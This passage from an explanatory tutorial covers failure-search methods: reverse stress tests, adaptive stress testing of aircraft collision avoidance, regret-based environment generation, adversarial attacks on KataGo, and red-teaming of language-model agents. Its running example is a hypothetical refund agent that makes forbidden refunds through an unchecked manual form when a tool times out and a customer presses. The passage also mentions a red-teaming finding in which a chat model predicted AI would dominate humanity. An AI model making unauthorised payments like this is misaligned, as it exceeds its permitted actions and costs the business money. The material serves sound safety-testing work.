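The published findings mostly concern weak models and wishful plans, so it is harder to establish what the banks learned than what the ECB learned about them. The findings don't include a case of a bank discovering a danger it hadn't known about, or evidence that any bank changed its business as a result. Such cases may exist but be unpublished, since supervisors keep individual banks' results confidential. For now, the exercise is good evidence that reverse stress tests produce varied scenarios and expose poor modelling, but much weaker evidence that they prevent failures.

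### What the method can't see

**A reverse stress test can find only scenarios that its designer can imagine or model.** Breuer and colleagues say that their search misses no harmful but plausible scenario, but they mean within their model of the portfolio, which had four economic factors: GDP, two interest rates and an exchange rate. In the ECB's exercise, 86 of the 110 banks named cyberattacks as an operational risk in their scenario, and 57 ranked them first. Operational losses of this kind didn't count towards the 300 basis points, so the search for a capital shortfall largely left out what many banks considered their main operational risk.

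An agent tester can widen the search by tracing the failure backwards before listing any conditions. For the refund agent, the failure is a forbidden refund leaving the shop's account without approval. Money can leave through the payment tool or the manual form. The tool checks the date, so that route requires the check to break or the agent to enter a false date. The form has no check, so the tester looks for what would make the agent use it, such as the payment tool not responding. The agent must also believe that the refund is allowed, which an outdated policy would explain.

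A tester who reasons this way finds two of the three settings, but probably won't find the third, the hurried customer, because nothing in the shop's systems connects a customer's tone to the payment route. That link exists only in the agent's behaviour, so the tester has to run the agent to find it. Nobody has a formula for f(x) like the one a bank uses to compute its loss, so the search for agent failures needs a program that tries conditions and learns from the results.

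**A bank that picks its own scenario may pick a convenient one.** It could choose a disaster so remote that nobody will demand changes, or one for which it already has a remedy. This could explain the simulations that had little to do with a bank's most exposed lending, but so could careless modelling, equally well. The FSA's guidance offered limited protection because firms had to document how they chose their final scenarios, but not the ones they had dismissed as too unlikely.

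An agent's supplier has a similar motive when it tests its own product. The shop should define the failure itself, ask for several different conditions that cause it, and use its own logs to estimate how common those conditions are. It should also see which conditions the supplier rejected and why, because a convenient choice is much easier to spot next to the alternatives.

**An extreme answer can mean a sound bank or an insensitive model.** Suppose the bank in the worked example underestimates its losses by half and uses w = (1, 0.5). The calculated failure scenario doubles, from (1.07, 0.86) to (2.14, 1.71), and the estimated chance of losing 3 or more drops from about 13 per cent to 1.2 per cent, although the bank's real risk hasn't changed.

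If a search finds that the refund agent breaks the rule only under bizarre conditions, the agent may be robust, or the test may be missing failures. The simulated customer may be too polite, the stand-in for the payment tool may recover too quickly, or the judge may overlook payments made through the manual form. The tester can check for these problems by planting a failure in a copy of the agent, instructing it to use the manual form after any time-out, whatever the customer's tone. This copy should fail often when it has the outdated policy. If the search doesn't find those failures, or the judge doesn't flag them, a clean result for the real agent is very weak evidence that it is robust.

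**A remedy that works for one customer may not work when many need it at once.** In a test with one customer, somebody always answers when the refund agent calls for staff. If the payment tool goes down on a busy afternoon, every open claim needs that person at once, and the queue grows as customers become impatient. The agent may face conditions that no single-customer test includes. A tester should simulate an outage with many conversations running at the same time and only as many staff as the shop really has.

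The tests should also include one version with all the agent's safeguards working. Otherwise the search may use up its tests on payments that the date check would have stopped. The FSA's rule likewise counted only failures that a firm's existing remedies could not prevent. The PRA's later version of the rule, in *Reverse stress testing* (2015), suggests using the failures as a starting point for recovery planning. The shop could do the same by rehearsing how it would notice a wrongful payment, suspend the agent's access to the form and get the money back.

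## How does an algorithm find the most likely path to a failure?

*Adaptive stress testing* is a form of failure search for systems in which the order of events matters. It tries to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure by running a simulation thousands of times and learning which chance events, in which order, lead there. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed the method for aircraft collision avoidance and describe it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020).

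### The objective and the reward

The *system under test* is whatever might fail, such as the refund agent. The *simulator* runs it together with its environment, one step at a time. *Disturbances* are chance events in that environment, such as a gust of wind, a pilot's sudden turn, or a payment tool timing out. The tester assigns each disturbance a probability, which may depend on what has happened so far.

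Let sₜ be the state of the simulator at step t and xₜ the disturbance at that step. A sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is then one condition x spread out over time. Among all the sequences that end in a failure, the search looks for the one that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ).

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn the largest total reward, can solve this problem if the reward expresses the same goal. At every step, the program receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a large penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the more probable of two failing runs earns more. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains that even a very improbable failure should earn more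 than a run without a failure. Lee and colleagues vary the penalty with the *miss distance*, such as how close two aircraft came, so that the search can distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight.

### One round of search on the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has the outdated policy and receives a claim that the current policy forbids. In the first step, the payment tool either works (99 per cent) or times out (1 per cent). In the second, the customer either waits or presses for speed. Customers press 10 per cent of the time when the tool works and 60 per cent when it times out. For simplicity, assume that the agent always makes the wrongful payment if the tool times out and the customer presses. The penalty is 20 if the payment tool stopped the refund, and 10 if nothing stopped it, but the agent was still waiting to pay.

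| Path | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool works, customer waits | 0.891 | −0.1 | 20 | −20.1 |
| Tool works, customer presses | 0.099 | −2.3 | 20 | −22.3 |
| Tool times out, customer waits | 0.004 | −5.5 | 10 | −15.5 |
| Tool times out, customer presses | 0.006 | −5.1 | 0 | −5.1 |

The wrongful payment has the highest total. If the penalty for every run without a failure were only 3, an ordinary conversation would score −3.1, and the search would select it instead.

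*Monte Carlo tree search*, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues adapted, keeps a tree of the disturbances it has tried and the average total that followed each one. Say it has completed three rounds. The tool worked in two of them, with totals of −20.1 and −22.3, and timed out in the third, with a patient customer and a total of −15.5. The fourth round goes like this:

1. *Selection.* The algorithm scores each branch as its average total plus c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of rounds including this one, n is the number of earlier rounds that took the branch, and the tester chooses c. The second term favours branches that the search has seldom tried. With c = 10, "works" scores −21.2 + 8.3 = −12.9 and "times out" scores −15.5 + 11.8 = −3.7, so the algorithm takes the time-out.
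2. *Expansion.* It adds a new branch below the time-out by drawing the customer's reaction from the stated probabilities. Say it draws a customer who presses for speed.
3. *Rollout.* In a longer conversation it would now draw the remaining steps at random. Here there are none.
4. *Update.* The agent pays through the manual form, for a total of −5.1. The average for "times out" rises from −15.5 to −10.3, and the algorithm saves the path as the best so far.

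The graded penalty brought the search back to the time-out branch one round sooner. With a flat penalty of 20, that branch would have averaged −25.5 and scored −13.7, so the search would have tried "works" in the fourth round instead. One round hardly matters with four paths, but a conversation with 20 steps and two options at each has more than a million paths.

The most likely path doesn't always lead to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose the conversation also included ten irrelevant details, each with a 50% chance of occurring, such as whether the customer says hello. Every exact path to the wrongful payment would become 1,024 times less probable, although the payment itself would be just as common. A rarer failure in a shorter conversation could then have the most likely path. Testers can avoid this by letting such details vary without counting their probabilities in the reward.

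### What the search found in ACAS X

An aircraft collision-avoidance system monitors nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. The international standard was TCAS, and the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace it. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X.

The prototypes came as compiled programs that hid their internal state. This is a problem for tree search, which has to return to earlier points in a run. So at each step, the team let the search choose only the *seed*, the number that sets the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test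 collision avoidance on ships. To deal with hidden state, their search instead uses a neural network that retains information from its earlier observations.

In the aircraft tests, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed alerts, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

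The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each, and in 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 runs for each. These are not accident rates, because the search steers encounters towards failure. In almost six million simulated encounters without that steering, about one in 5,700 ended in a near-collision with a later prototype in use.

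Several of the failures involved bad timing. Two aircraft would cross in altitude after an alert but before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found cases where the system told all of them to follow the same climb rate, because it coordinates aircraft in pairs and each had received conflicting messages. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design faults.

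Other failures depended on a doubtful model of pilots. In some, an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get.

The team also compared tree search with random sampling, giving both the same computing time on the same laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. Matching computing time rather than the number of runs was fair because tree search does extra calculations between runs. But random sampling is a weak baseline when failures are this rare. The paper mentions stronger methods, such as importance sampling, which deliberately draws dangerous events more often, but doesn't include them in the comparison.

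### Failures that only the new system has

A developer replacing an old system also wants to know what the new one does worse. *Differential* adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old. The reward rises when the new system fails or nearly fails, and falls when the old one does. It also includes the log-probabilities from both simulators, so the search still favors likely events.

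Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft situations for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of those 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision. When they searched instead for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't, 39 did. The 28 paths came from 10 situations and the 39 from 22, which is a more informative comparison because paths from the same situation can be near copies. The numbers are small, but they agree with large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

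The individual cases were probably more useful to the designers than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, so it spares pilots many unnecessary alarms. In some of the cases, one aircraft was turning while climbing very fast, and the later alert left too little time to respond.

The shop could run the same comparison when its supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent. But the two conversations diverge as soon as the agents say different things, and the same seed can then produce a patient customer in one and an angry customer in the other. Before blaming the new model, the shop should rerun the case several times, keeping the customer's behaviour fixed.

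### Unavoidable failures, repeated failures and slow simulators

The reward counts every failure equally, so the search often returns failures that the system could not have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car at a pedestrian crossing and found that the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. They then added a set of formal driving rules and counted a collision only if the car had broken them for more than a chosen share of the run. With this change, the search returned only collisions in which the car had behaved improperly, but the new criterion guaranteed that result. Better evidence that the change helped is one of the cases the search found, in which sensor noise caused the car not to stop at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

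For the refund agent, the equivalent rule is to count a wrongful payment as a failure only if the agent had a permitted alternative. A tester who can't write such a rule can use regret, which is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. Regret is zero when no agent could have done better.

The search also tends to keep finding the same failure, because the paths most similar to a likely failure are often likely failures too. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues collected 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a stopped car. They then added a reward for paths that differed from those already found. With the same number of search rounds, a new set of 25 failures included 4 in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. A pedestrian still caused the other 15,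 so rewarding variety doesn't remove the need for a fault rule. They tested the reward and the rule separately and left combining them to future work.

Corso and colleagues measured difference by the distance between the routes that cars and pedestrians took. Comparing the wording of the refund agent's transcripts would work less well, because two conversations can contain the same failure with almost no sentences in common. The shop would do better to compare which tools the agent used and which settings had changed.

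A third problem is that a realistic simulator may be too slow for thousands of runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for a failure in a crude simulator first, then adapt it to the realistic one. Their algorithm starts the realistic simulator near the end of the failing run, where only a few more steps are needed, and learns to cause a failure from there. It then moves the starting point back towards the beginning. If it repeatedly finds no failure, it rejects the original failure as a product of the crude simulator.

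When its second stage learned from scratch, the two-stage search needed between 4.7 and 44.1 per cent as many realistic steps as a direct search in four comparisons. This saves time only if crude steps run much faster than realistic ones. In the case with the smallest saving, the method took 25,600 crude steps and 19,760 realistic ones, slightly more in total than the direct search's 44,800. On DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from failures found in the crude simulator could make the search miss those that exist only in the realistic one.

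The shop could save money by searching with a fast stand-in for the payment system and a simple scripted customer. Replacing the agent with a cheaper model would be riskier, because the cheaper model may not have the same weaknesses.

### What has to change for a language-model agent

Lee and colleagues could estimate probabilities from radar records. For a language-model agent, there is no ready-made model of how often documents go out of date, tools fail or customers lose patience. Many of these disturbances are also choices between separate options rather than quantities. Testers can roughly measure how unlikely a quantity is, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, by its distance from the average, but they can't measure a distance like that between a missing policy document and an outdated one.

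Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had the same problem with simulated drivers who could brake, accelerate or change lane. They replaced the probability in the reward with a score from a neural network trained on people's judgements of which situations were dangerous. In one of two set-ups, the median share of a failing run that broke the driving rules was 32 per cent with this score, compared with 21 per cent with a reward based on following distance. The failures became more dangerous, but the method no longer searched for the most likely one.

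In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) also left probability out when they searched 240 prompt settings for language models driving simulated cars. They note that a tester could add a penalty for rare sensor faults. A tester could also use a language model to estimate how likely a piece of text is, as Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *ASTPrompter*, but text that a model rates as likely isn't necessarily what customers write.

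The shop can estimate some probabilities from its logs, and rough estimates are often good enough. Suppose the search finds the path in the table, with a probability of 0.006, and another path to a wrongful payment, with a probability of 0.002. If time-outs are one-fifth as common as the shop thinks, the first probability falls to 0.0012 and the second path becomes the more likely one. The shop should still fix both. Errors in the probabilities matter more when they make the search miss a path, so repeating the search with different estimates is worthwhile.

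The search also needs to change because the agent itself behaves randomly. Replaying the same seeds may not reproduce a conversation with a language model, so the shop should save the transcript and the state of every tool at each step and restart from those saved points. It should also run each promising path x several times to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails on that path. Adding log f(x) to the log-probabilities of the disturbances makes the search maximise p(x) × f(x), the probability that the disturbances occur and the agent fails, instead of p(x) alone.

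Even a well-designed search can fail to find a failure that exists. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed it. Tree search is certain to find the best path only as the number of rounds grows without limit. In a 20-step conversation with two options per step, 2,000 rounds would cover at most 0.2 per cent of the paths.

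Some of the tests should therefore not depend on the search's guesses. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly when the hardest tasks expose no failures and nobody knows where failures lie. The shop already has 64 tests spread this way, which cover every combination of three settings. It could run those first, then start the search from any test in which the agent tried to make a forbidden payment, even if a safeguard blocked the payment.

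## What does adversarial environment generation in reinforcement learning add?

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning also write programs that search for conditions in which an agent does badly, usually so that the agent can practise in them. Such a program, called a *generator*, builds environments such as mazes, and the agent learns by trying to solve them. As with adaptive stress testing, a badly designed generator can return failures that no agent could have avoided. Scoring environments by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result, corrects this without a written rule for deciding when the agent is at fault.

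### Why a reward for failure produces impossible environments

A generator that is rewarded for lowering the agent's score can make the task impossible. In a maze, its best strategy is to wall off the goal, so the agent scores zero however skilful it is and has nothing to learn from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in mazes and with a simulated hopping robot. In the robot experiment, the generator pushed on the robot's joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the maximum force it could use rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. At full force, the generator made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

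Their solution was to reward the generator for regret. Let U(π, x) be the average score in environment x of an agent with policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions. The agent's regret there is

regret(π, x) = max U(π′, x) − U(π, x),

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. The generator looks for the environment with the largest regret, and the agent learns to make that largest regret as small as possible. This objective, *minimax regret*, is

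min over π of [max over x of regret(π, x)].

Nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated environment, so Dennis and colleagues let a second agent's score stand in for it. Their algorithm, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. The generator builds an environment.
2. The agent in training (the *protagonist*) and the second agent (the *antagonist*) each play it several times.
3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
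4. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three learn from the result.

Three environments show the difference between the two rewards. The third column gives the generator's reward if it earns 1 minus the protagonist's score.

| Environment | Scores (protagonist, antagonist) | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
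| Impossible | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Easy | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the protagonist fails | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A generator rewarded for the protagonist's failure picks an impossible environment, while one rewarded for regret, the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, picks an environment that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Regret is zero when both agents fail or both succeed. If the agents also get more reward for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores highest in simple environments, so the generator does best with the easiest task that the protagonist can't do. Once the protagonist has learned that task, the generator has to find a harder one.

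Minimising the largest regret can also guarantee an agent that succeeds in every solvable environment, if such an agent exists. Suppose every failure scores between 0 and 0.1 and every success between 0.9 and 1. An agent that succeeds wherever success is possible never has a regret above 0.1, while an agent that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 0.8 there. Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the protagonist reaches minimax regret if training settles at a point where neither side can gain by changing, but nothing ensures that training will settle.

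In practice, agents trained with PAIRED did better than the alternatives on two difficult hand-designed mazes, but still reached the goal in only 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained against a generator rewarded when they failed reached it in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes never did.

The antagonist is an imperfect stand-in for the best possible agent. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator isn't rewarded for building more mazes like it. Comparing one agent's best score with the other's average also counts inconsistency as regret. Two identical agents that each solve a maze half the time, with four runs each, would produce an expected regret of about 0.44. This matters less to a tester, because even one good run proves that a good outcome was possible.

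### Replaying and editing useful environments

A generator is hard to train because it places dozens of walls before it gets feedback on whether the maze was useful. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses no generator. It draws environments at random, scores each by how much the agent might still learn from it, and returns to those with high scores. The score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own future reward. In the simplest version, an environment's chance of replay is proportional to 1 divided by its rank by score, so three environments would get 55, 27 and 18 per cent of the replays. The method also gives a share of replays to environments the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

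The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. Replay significantly improved the results in 10 of the games. Combined with the previous leading method, it raised the average score to 76 per cent above the standard baseline. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) then connected replay to PAIRED. It showed that a version of replay in which the agent learns only from replayed environments, and not from the random ones used to find them, has a guarantee similar to PAIRED's if training settles.

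Randomly generated environments are rarely intricate, so *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, a method that edits environments that already have high estimated regret. ACCEL starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few walls, tests the agent in each edited room, and keeps the room if its estimated regret is high. Agents trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of the mazes they had never seen, while agents trained with replay alone solved less than 80 per cent.

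ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small edit to a high-regret environment usually produces another high-regret environment. This assumption fails for the refund agent if the tester counts only completed payments, because no single change or pair of changes produces a completed payment. The assumption comes closer to holding if the search also scores near-failures.

Each of the shop's conditions has 15 neighbours that differ from it in one setting. Starting from the ordinary condition with a forbidden claim, the search can reach the known weakness in three edits, each of which leaves a trace in the log: first a blocked payment, then an agent waiting to pay, then a completed payment. If the agent behaves the same way every time and the search follows the right trace after each edit, it needs at most 45 runs, compared with 64 for the list that covers every combination of three settings.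 A weakness that required four settings would take up to 15 more runs, whereas a list covering every combination of four settings needs at least 256. The search loses this advantage if any edit leaves no trace.

### Do the scores measure regret?

Replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own runs. One common estimate compares the agent's best score so far in an environment with the score it predicts. Another averages the amounts by which the agent did better than it predicted, which is a counterintuitive way to look for failures.

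*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both estimates on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation tasks, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It compared the estimates with *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for tasks the agent always or never solves. The first estimate had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. The second was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that it also gave high scores to tasks the agent had already mastered. The agents therefore spent much of their training on tasks they could already do.

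This test supported the idea of regret more than it supported the estimates of it. When Rutherford and colleagues allowed only solvable tasks and scored each by its failure rate, 1 − p, training worked about as well as with learnability. When they also allowed impossible tasks, the same score did badly because using it led to the selection of those tasks. A tester who can rule out impossible conditions can therefore search on failure rate directly, without estimating regret.

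They also devised a way to measure an agent's worst-case performance. They draw 10,000 solvable environments, run the agent ten times in each, and select, say, the worst 1 per cent. Then they run the agent again in those and report only the new results, so that bad luck in the first round doesn't distort the measure. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time everywhere would, by chance, fail at least five of its ten runs in about 16 of the 10,000 environments, and only fresh runs would show that these were no harder than the rest. Training methods with similar average results differed clearly on this measure.

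Among later papers, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability, while *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) propose better estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues use mazes with a key and a locked door. Only a few random mazes require the key, because in most of them the agent can walk round the door. Choosing mazes by learnability worked poorly there, perhaps because it considers only whether a run succeeded and not what happened along the way. Their own estimate picks out runs in which the agent reached a promising position and then did worse than it should have. Combined with a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it, the estimate gave the best results, but training took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL.

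An agent's predictions can be too high, so an impossible maze might score well on this estimate. Mead and colleagues prevent that by giving a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. That is reasonable in training, but a safety tester who used the same rule would discard every condition in which the agent always fails. Learnability has the same drawback, since a condition where the refund agent makes a wrongful payment half the time would score 0.25, and one where it does so every time would score 0. A tester should be at least as interested in the second condition as in the first, even though the first is more useful for training.

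Regret has also been applied to language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats it as a way to keep training environments from being too easy or too hard. The survey also describes programs that write environments as code, each with a database, tools and a test for success. Such programs could also generate conditions for testing, but someone would have to check that the test for success covers safety.

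### Searching for different weaknesses

Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same failure repeatedly. The MADRID method addresses this by dividing the conditions into cells and keeping the worst condition found in each. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applied it to TiZero, a team of simulated football players that had trained for 45 days and was the strongest of its kind.

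The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells and sorted situations by the cell where the ball starts. The search takes a saved situation, moves the players and the ball slightly, and plays it out. It then measures the regret, which is how much better a reference team does against TiZero than TiZero does against itself. If the new situation has higher regret than the one saved for its cell, it replaces the saved one. There was no perfect team to supply the best possible score, so the researchers used 51 reference teams: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple programmed teams.

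In about 90 per cent of the situations the search found, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and rarely tackled, so an opponent could walk the ball past three of them. These failures didn't show up in average results, because TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies in random situations.

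A version of the search that kept the cells but drew new situations at random, instead of editing earlier ones, did almost as well at first and then fell behind, which is good evidence that editing helps. The size of the regret is less certain. Each estimate averages only four runs of a game that involves a lot of chance, so a search that keeps the highest estimate in each cell will tend to keep some that are high by luck. Rerunning the final situations, as Rutherford and colleagues do, would correct for that.

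For the refund agent, each cell could pair one state of the policy document with one state of the payment tool. That gives 16 cells of 64 conditions each, and the known weakness lies in only one cell. A search that kept the worst condition in every cell would keep searching the other 15 after finding the wrongful payment.

### Beating superhuman Go programs, and trying to stop it

In Go, the opponent is the condition that matters most. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights.

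The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This attacker won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

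Amateurs easily beat the attacker, which shows that KataGo's losses were avoidable. They serve the same role as the antagonist in PAIRED. The weakness was also simple enough for a person to exploit. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. With more training against the improved version, it won 47 per cent of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

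- **More training on examples of the attack.** A new attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version with a trick that had nothing to do with rings.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 per cent of games at the same search setting, with about a quarter of the defender's training computation.
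- **A different kind of neural network.** An attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took few resources but gave little protection against variations that a human player would hardly notice.

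For the shop, this means replaying an old failure is a weak test of a repair. Suppose the shop trains the refund agent on transcripts of hurried customers and time-outs until the agent stops using the manual form in those conversations. The agent may have learned to call staff when it can't confirm a refund, or only to be careful when it sees the word "hurry". A new search against the repaired agent could show which it learned. Removing the agent's access to the form would be more reliable than either lesson, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

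### Separating the agent's errors from impossible tasks

A reference agent's failure doesn't prove a task impossible, since a better one might succeed. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which uses a search program instead of a second trained agent. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, then a planner searches for any sequence of the agent's actions that reaches the goal safely. If the agent fails where the planner finds such a sequence, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent, and if the planner finds none, to the environment.

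The researchers tested ordinary agents and versions they had damaged on purpose by hiding information, giving them a poor reward, or both. The table gives average counts for 10,000 tasks in three of their simulations.

| Simulation | Impossible tasks | Errors by the ordinary agent | Errors by the damaged agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 48 | 98 | 3,373 to 8,998 |
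| Avoiding another aircraft | 25 | 263 | 96 to 125 |

The lava grid results are the best evidence for the method, because a tester who counted every failure there would have reported 6,815 for an agent that made no mistakes. In the other two simulations, nearly all the tasks were possible, so the planner ruled out much less. In the aircraft simulation, the damaged agents made fewer errors than the ordinary one. This is puzzling, and it suggests caution in using such counts to compare agents.

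Finding a safe plan proves that the task was possible, but a failed search proves the opposite only if it was exhaustive, and Mehta and colleagues limited the planner to an hour and a half per task. Unlike the agent, the planner can also try actions in the simulator and back out of those that turn out to be unsafe, so it may find a route that the agent had no way of knowing about.

### Measuring regret in harm

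All these methods compute regret from a reward, so they can miss a harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose the shop's reward is 1 for a claim settled on the spot and 0.6 for one passed to staff. On a forbidden claim, the refund agent pays through the manual form and scores 1, while a careful reference passes it to staff and scores 0.6. The agent's regret against that reference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so a search for high regret would steer away from the failure the shop is worried about.

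The shop can compare failure probabilities instead:

safety regret(x) = f(x) for the agent − f(x) for the reference.

A script that always leaves the claim open and calls staff never makes a wrongful payment, so the safety regret relative to that script equals the agent's f(x). A safe reference is harder to find when inaction can also cause harm, as when an agent controls a vehicle or monitors a patient.

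The script proves that a safe outcome existed, but it would be useless at the refund desk. A more demanding reference also pays the customers who deserve a refund, using only the information that the agent has. One such reference submits every claim to the payment tool, accepts its answer, and calls staff if no answer comes. This works even with the outdated policy, because the tool checks the date. If the refund agent makes a wrongful payment where this reference doesn't, the shop knows that its agent could have acted safely and usefully, and can use the reference's actions as a guide for the repair.

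## How is failure search run on language-model agents?

To test the refund agent, a generator has to write a customer's messages, a policy document and the payment tool's replies, whereas a maze generator only has to place walls. Another language model, called the *proposer*, does this writing. It writes or picks a condition, the agent runs under it, and a judge scores the record of the run for the failure the tester has named. The proposer then uses the score to choose the next condition.

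Suppose the proposer has tried an outdated policy together with a payment tool that times out. The agent waited, retried and paid nothing, but it had clearly decided that the refund was due, so the judge gave the run 4 out of 10. The proposer keeps those two settings and tries a less patient customer. Without the score, it would have no reason to prefer that change to hundreds of others. A system that writes scenarios without seeing results isn't searching, though it can still produce a useful test suite.

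### Searching through text

One way to make text searchable is to list the changes that the search can make to it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested models that drive a simulated car. Their search can make nine changes to the prompt, such as hiding the speed readings, adding sensor noise or shuffling the details, and the permitted combinations give their 240 settings. The shop's 1,024 conditions are the same kind of list. Such a list doesn't fix the exact wording, though, and a customer can press for speed in many different ways.

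Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that optimising a single prompt tends to produce wording so particular that no user would type it, while a fixed set of prompts is too small to catch rare failures. They therefore search over categories of prompts, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model writes several ordinary queries in each category, the target model answers them, and the category gets a score that combines the scores of the answers, such as their average.

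The method beat its baselines in tests on seven chat models and twelve rules of conduct. It found categories of prompts that a fixed test set would probably not include, such as requests in Chinese for technology forecasts covering hundreds or thousands of years. These requests led Llama 3.1 8B to predict that AI would dominate humanity.

"Presses for speed" is a category in this sense, so the shop should have the proposer write several different hurried customers and average the results. One of the two algorithms in the paper also helps identify which part of a category matters. It keeps a pool of the worst cases so far, has a strong model describe what they have in common, and then tests queries that share only some of those features. Suppose the shop's search has linked wrongful payments to an outdated policy, a time-out, a hurried customer and a long history. The tests might show that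 the payments continue without the long history but stop if any of the other three is missing.

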